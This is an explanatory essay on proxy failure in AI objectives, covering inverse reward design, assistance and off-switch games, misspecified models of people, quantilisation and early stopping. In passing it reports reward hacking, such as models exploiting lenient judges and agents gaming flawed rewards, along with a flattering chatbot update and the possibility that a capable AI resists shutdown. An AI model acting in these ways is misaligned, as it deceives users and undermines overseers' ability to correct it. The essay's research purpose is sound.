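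1. No objective that people write down, or fit to data, will include everything users care about.
2. A system that searches hard enough for a high score will sacrifice what its objective leaves out, as the proxy theorems show for simple models.
3. A system should therefore either treat its objective as evidence about what people want, or stop short of maximising it.

Neth describes the problem as a dilemma. Nobody can write down the kind of broad utility function that might capture what people value, but maximising a narrow one that can be written down risks proxy failure. The argument is strongest for systems with many options and a lot of freedom to act. A route planner that ignores scenery probably doesn't need an uncertain objective or weaker optimisation.

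### Reading an objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she gives it points for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her points do not cover.

Their method assumes that Alice chose points that produced good behaviour in the world she had in mind. The more true value the written reward produces there, the more likely she was to write it:

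probability of the written reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards she might have meant from the one she wrote. Her training world contained no lava, so every possible value of lava fits her choice equally well, and the robot remains uncertain about what lava is worth.

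Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step on dirt. It can take a detour of ten steps on dirt, or go straight across two cells of dirt and two of lava. It assigns equal probability to three values for a cell of lava.

| True value of a lava cell | Going straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −102 | −10 |
| −1 | −4 | −10 |
| +48 | 94 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |

A robot that maximised the average of the possible rewards would still cross the lava, because that average is itself a single fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst case, which is −102 for crossing and −10 for the detour.

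In simulations, this robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the written reward literally, even when nobody had given it a way to detect lava. It had more trouble when the terrain had been labelled by a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to infer which rewards on its raw observations would explain behaviour planned from those labels, and how uncertain to be about those rewards.

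The bank's fraud software could apply the same reasoning. If the bank had tested its 5,000-euro limit only on customers at home, the limit would be weak evidence of what the bank wants for a customer who has announced a trip.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar cells were gold, worth 48 each, it would still take the detour. The method needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it assumes designers' errors are not systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would do better if it asked the designer about cases it was unsure of.

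### When asking beats acting

An assistance game models a system that can ask its user questions. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows at first. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does and says, and the best assistant is the one that earns the highest expected reward together with that person. Because the reward is shared, the model describes an assistant that works for its user, not one whose operator earns money from clicks.

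Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a train for Friday. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the morning train and a 30% chance that they want the evening one. The right ticket is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one −10. Reading and answering a question is worth −1.

| Assistant's choice | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|
| Book the morning train | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
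| Ask "Morning or evening?", then book | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Ask "Anything else I should know?" and learn nothing, then book the morning train | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The specific question is worth asking if the assistant is less than 95% sure of the answer. Above 95%, the expected loss from a wrong ticket is smaller than the loss from asking. The value of asking also depends on how reliably users answer. If they misread the question and gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking would be worth 4, the same as guessing.

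The same reasoning applies to letting people switch a system off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a system has an incentive to allow this if it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is fairly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that when the person's rationality is limited, a system with no uncertainty will not defer to them.

Questions take up users' time, and too many would make an assistant useless. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds penalties to the game for making users read a question, write an answer or put up with a wrong action, and lets users set how large those penalties are. Language models also tend to ask safe, generic questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*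 (2026). Its method has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to narrow down the user's goal and help it complete the task.

Even a good question helps only if the user answers it. MovieLens members ignored nearly all the prompts they saw, though people may be more willing to answer an assistant that is about to spend their money.

### A building assistant that cannot see the plan

Researchers had long solved assistance games only for problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger problem, in which a person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft and only the person can see the plan. The grid has 1,100 cells and ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Either player earns 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each wrong change.

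A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant gains by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

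In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search through possible futures uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. They compared it with two assistants based on imitation, using a simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
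| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the better imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero impressed them by learning from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

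These results show that a system can be useful while uncertain which of an enormous number of goals its user has. But the researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with a system trained on people's ratings, as companies train chatbots, so the results do not show that assistance games work better than that method. Such a comparison would have been hard to set up in this game.

Training also required an exact score, which the researchers could calculate because they had the plans. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one language model play a user with a written task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain less by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would be given the real task. But the written task and the judge's verdict would both be proxies, and models trained on rubrics have already learned to exploit lenient judges.

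### Misreading people

A system that infers goals from behaviour needs a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes people are noisily rational, meaning they pick better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) called this model useful but "completely wrong".

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. Suppose the nearby option is worth 3 and the distant one 10, and the person chooses the nearby one nine times out of ten. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, these choices imply that the nearby option is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the distant one, when it is actually worth 7 less. An assistant that acted on this inference would keep the person away from the option they would like best. In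 the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best option the person had for the worst, and learns the opposite of what they want.

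People are also often still finding out what they like. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a system that ignored this could leave a person worse off than if they had no help. The standard game assumes a fixed goal, so it doesn't cover preferences that the assistant itself changes.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) examines how accurate a model of human choice needs to be to infer a reward. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model is sure to help. Dragan thinks the main assumption is probably not exactly true of real people, but close.

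The Minecraft experiments suggest that better models of people are feasible. Simulated builders that pursued the plan almost perfectly finished about 97% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and they predicted people's moves badly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated builders. The best assistants trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of real people. Those builders finished 44% of a house in five minutes and relied on recordings of only five people. However, building a house from a visible plan is much simpler than deciding how to spend an evening.

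### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

The other response to an incomplete objective is to optimise it less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this through quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in the same situation. A 0.1-quantiliser ranks those actions by how well they meet the objective and picks one at random from the top 10%.

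A 0.1-quantiliser can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If one in 10,000 human trades would crash a market, the quantiliser makes such a trade at most once in 1,000 trades. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. For a 0.01-quantiliser, which picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

The chatbot with three possible answers shows what this can achieve. Its worst answer, C, is normally rare but has the highest proxy score. The table shows the results as the chatbot picks from a smaller and smaller top share of its answers.

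| Top share used | How often it gives C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (normal behaviour) | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A moderate setting beats both normal behaviour and full optimisation. But the designer sees only the proxy score, which rises all the way down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that tightening the setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

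*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the conditions for a guarantee on a quantiliser's performance. Carey splits true performance into the written reward and an unwritten part. People's demonstrations must do reasonably well on the unwritten part on average, and there must be a limit to how good that part can be. Without such a limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee, because a few superb demonstrations could offset many terrible ones in the average, and the quantiliser might keep only the terrible ones.

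Carey tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximised them leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, where no guarantee applied. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, where a guarantee did apply. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated what the theory describes.

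Further difficulties arise when a system acts many times. If it chooses each of ten steps from the top 10%, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. MIRI acknowledges that standard quantilisers do badly in repeated situations.

Chatbot developers commonly use a related method, which penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines when such restraint stops helping. In one of its simulations, a program drew up to 65,536 options and kept the one with the highest proxy score, which was the option's true value plus a random error. When the errors came from a normal distribution, drawing more options kept raising the winner's true value. When they came from a distribution in which enormous values are fairly common, the winner was hardly better than a random option, because its high score nearly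 always came from a huge error.

### Stopping before the proxy turns

A designer can also limit optimisation by ending training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each policy is a point in a space and each reward function is a direction in it. The smaller the angle between two reward functions, the more similarly they rank policies.

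Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. Then it reaches a boundary, because a policy cannot take an action more often than always, and has to slide along the boundary at an angle to the proxy. Each further boundary makes that angle larger. Let α be the current angle between the policy's movement and the proxy, and θ the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward is certain to rise as long as α + θ is below 90°. This gives a rule that uses only the proxy:

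stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value

If θ is 30°, training should stop once the gain has fallen to half. If θ is 10°, it can continue until the gain is down to about 17%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 simulated cases in small artificial environments. Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented this in every case, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that maximising the proxy caused no such fall in about four cases out of five. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

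The rule requires knowing θ, which a designer might estimate by having experts judge the true reward in a sample of cases. Overestimating θ merely stops training too soon, but underestimating it can make the result as bad as with no rule.

### Neth's three responses to proxy failure

Neth considers three ways to avoid proxy failure and finds serious problems with each. The first is to give up writing a utility function and require only that a system's preferences be coherent. For example, a system that prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should prefer *a* to *c*. Theorems in decision theory show that any agent whose preferences satisfy a set of such axioms acts as if it were maximising some utility function. But the axioms don't restrict which outcomes have high utility, so a coherent system could still kill everyone. To be useful, the system would also have to satisfy the user's preferences,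 which someone would have to measure. Under the theorems' assumptions, measuring those preferences is equivalent to measuring the user's true utility.

Changing the proxy over time is more promising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can reach the best possible state if its proxy always tracks the features on which extra resources currently do the most and the least good, while all other features stay fixed. In their recommender example, true utility is the sum of four features whose squares add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue is at 7, engagement quality at 5, diversity at 3 and wellbeing at 4, for a total of 19. Extra resources do the most good when they go to diversity and the least when they go to revenue, so the proxy should be the sum of those two. Maximising it with the other two fixed brings both to about 5.4 and the total to 19.9. Wellbeing is now the lowest feature,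 so the proxy has to change again.

This requires someone to measure every feature and how much true utility would change with each. Neth points out that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once can help, but they may all miss the same thing.

In Neth's last response, "chill optimization", the designer builds the best proxy available, lets the system maximise it, and stops when things start to get worse. The designer then looks for a better proxy and begins again. This needs much less information, because it requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how high it is. OpenAI did something like this when it began to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flattering, three days after the update had reached all users.

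It can be hard to tell even whether true utility is rising or falling. Facebook weighted angry reactions heavily for about three years before cutting the weight to zero. Harm may appear late, or have a cause other than the system, such as a natural disaster or a hostile outsider. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep going, and a capable AI system might resist being switched off. Stopping also does not guarantee any improvement over the starting point, since true utility may fall from the first step. Neth still finds the approach plausible for public policy and AI, and it seems the most practical of the three, at least where harm appears quickly and can be reversed.

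### What caution costs

Systems that treat their objective as uncertain can perform better than systems that follow it literally, because they use more information. AssistanceZero saved its simulated builder about a quarter of the work, and the train assistant's question raised the expected value from 4 to 9. However, these systems take up the user's time and miss some opportunities when nobody is available to answer their questions.

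This approach assumes that the system's list of possible goals includes something close to the real one, and that its model of people is roughly right. If either assumption fails, the system can assign a high probability to a wrong goal. It will then optimise for that goal as strongly as any other maximiser, and may do so without consulting anyone.

Quantilisation and early stopping do not need a theory of how people choose, so they still offer some protection in that situation. They do need a trusted source of ordinary behaviour, or a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward. They also give up performance even when the objective is good. A 0.1-quantiliser based on human Go players would make AlphaGo's surprising winning move at most ten times as often as those players do, which is still almost never. Marklund and colleagues found that a constrained agent can do better with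 a poor objective, which is a reason to accept this loss where mistakes could be catastrophic.

An assistant that books trains can therefore rely mostly on asking questions, since its user is present and a wrong ticket is a small loss. An agent that maintains a power grid's software needs firmer limits, because nobody can answer questions about tricks that nobody has thought of. The two approaches can also be combined. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to detect when a system needs more information about the true reward. The system could then ask people and continue with a better objective.
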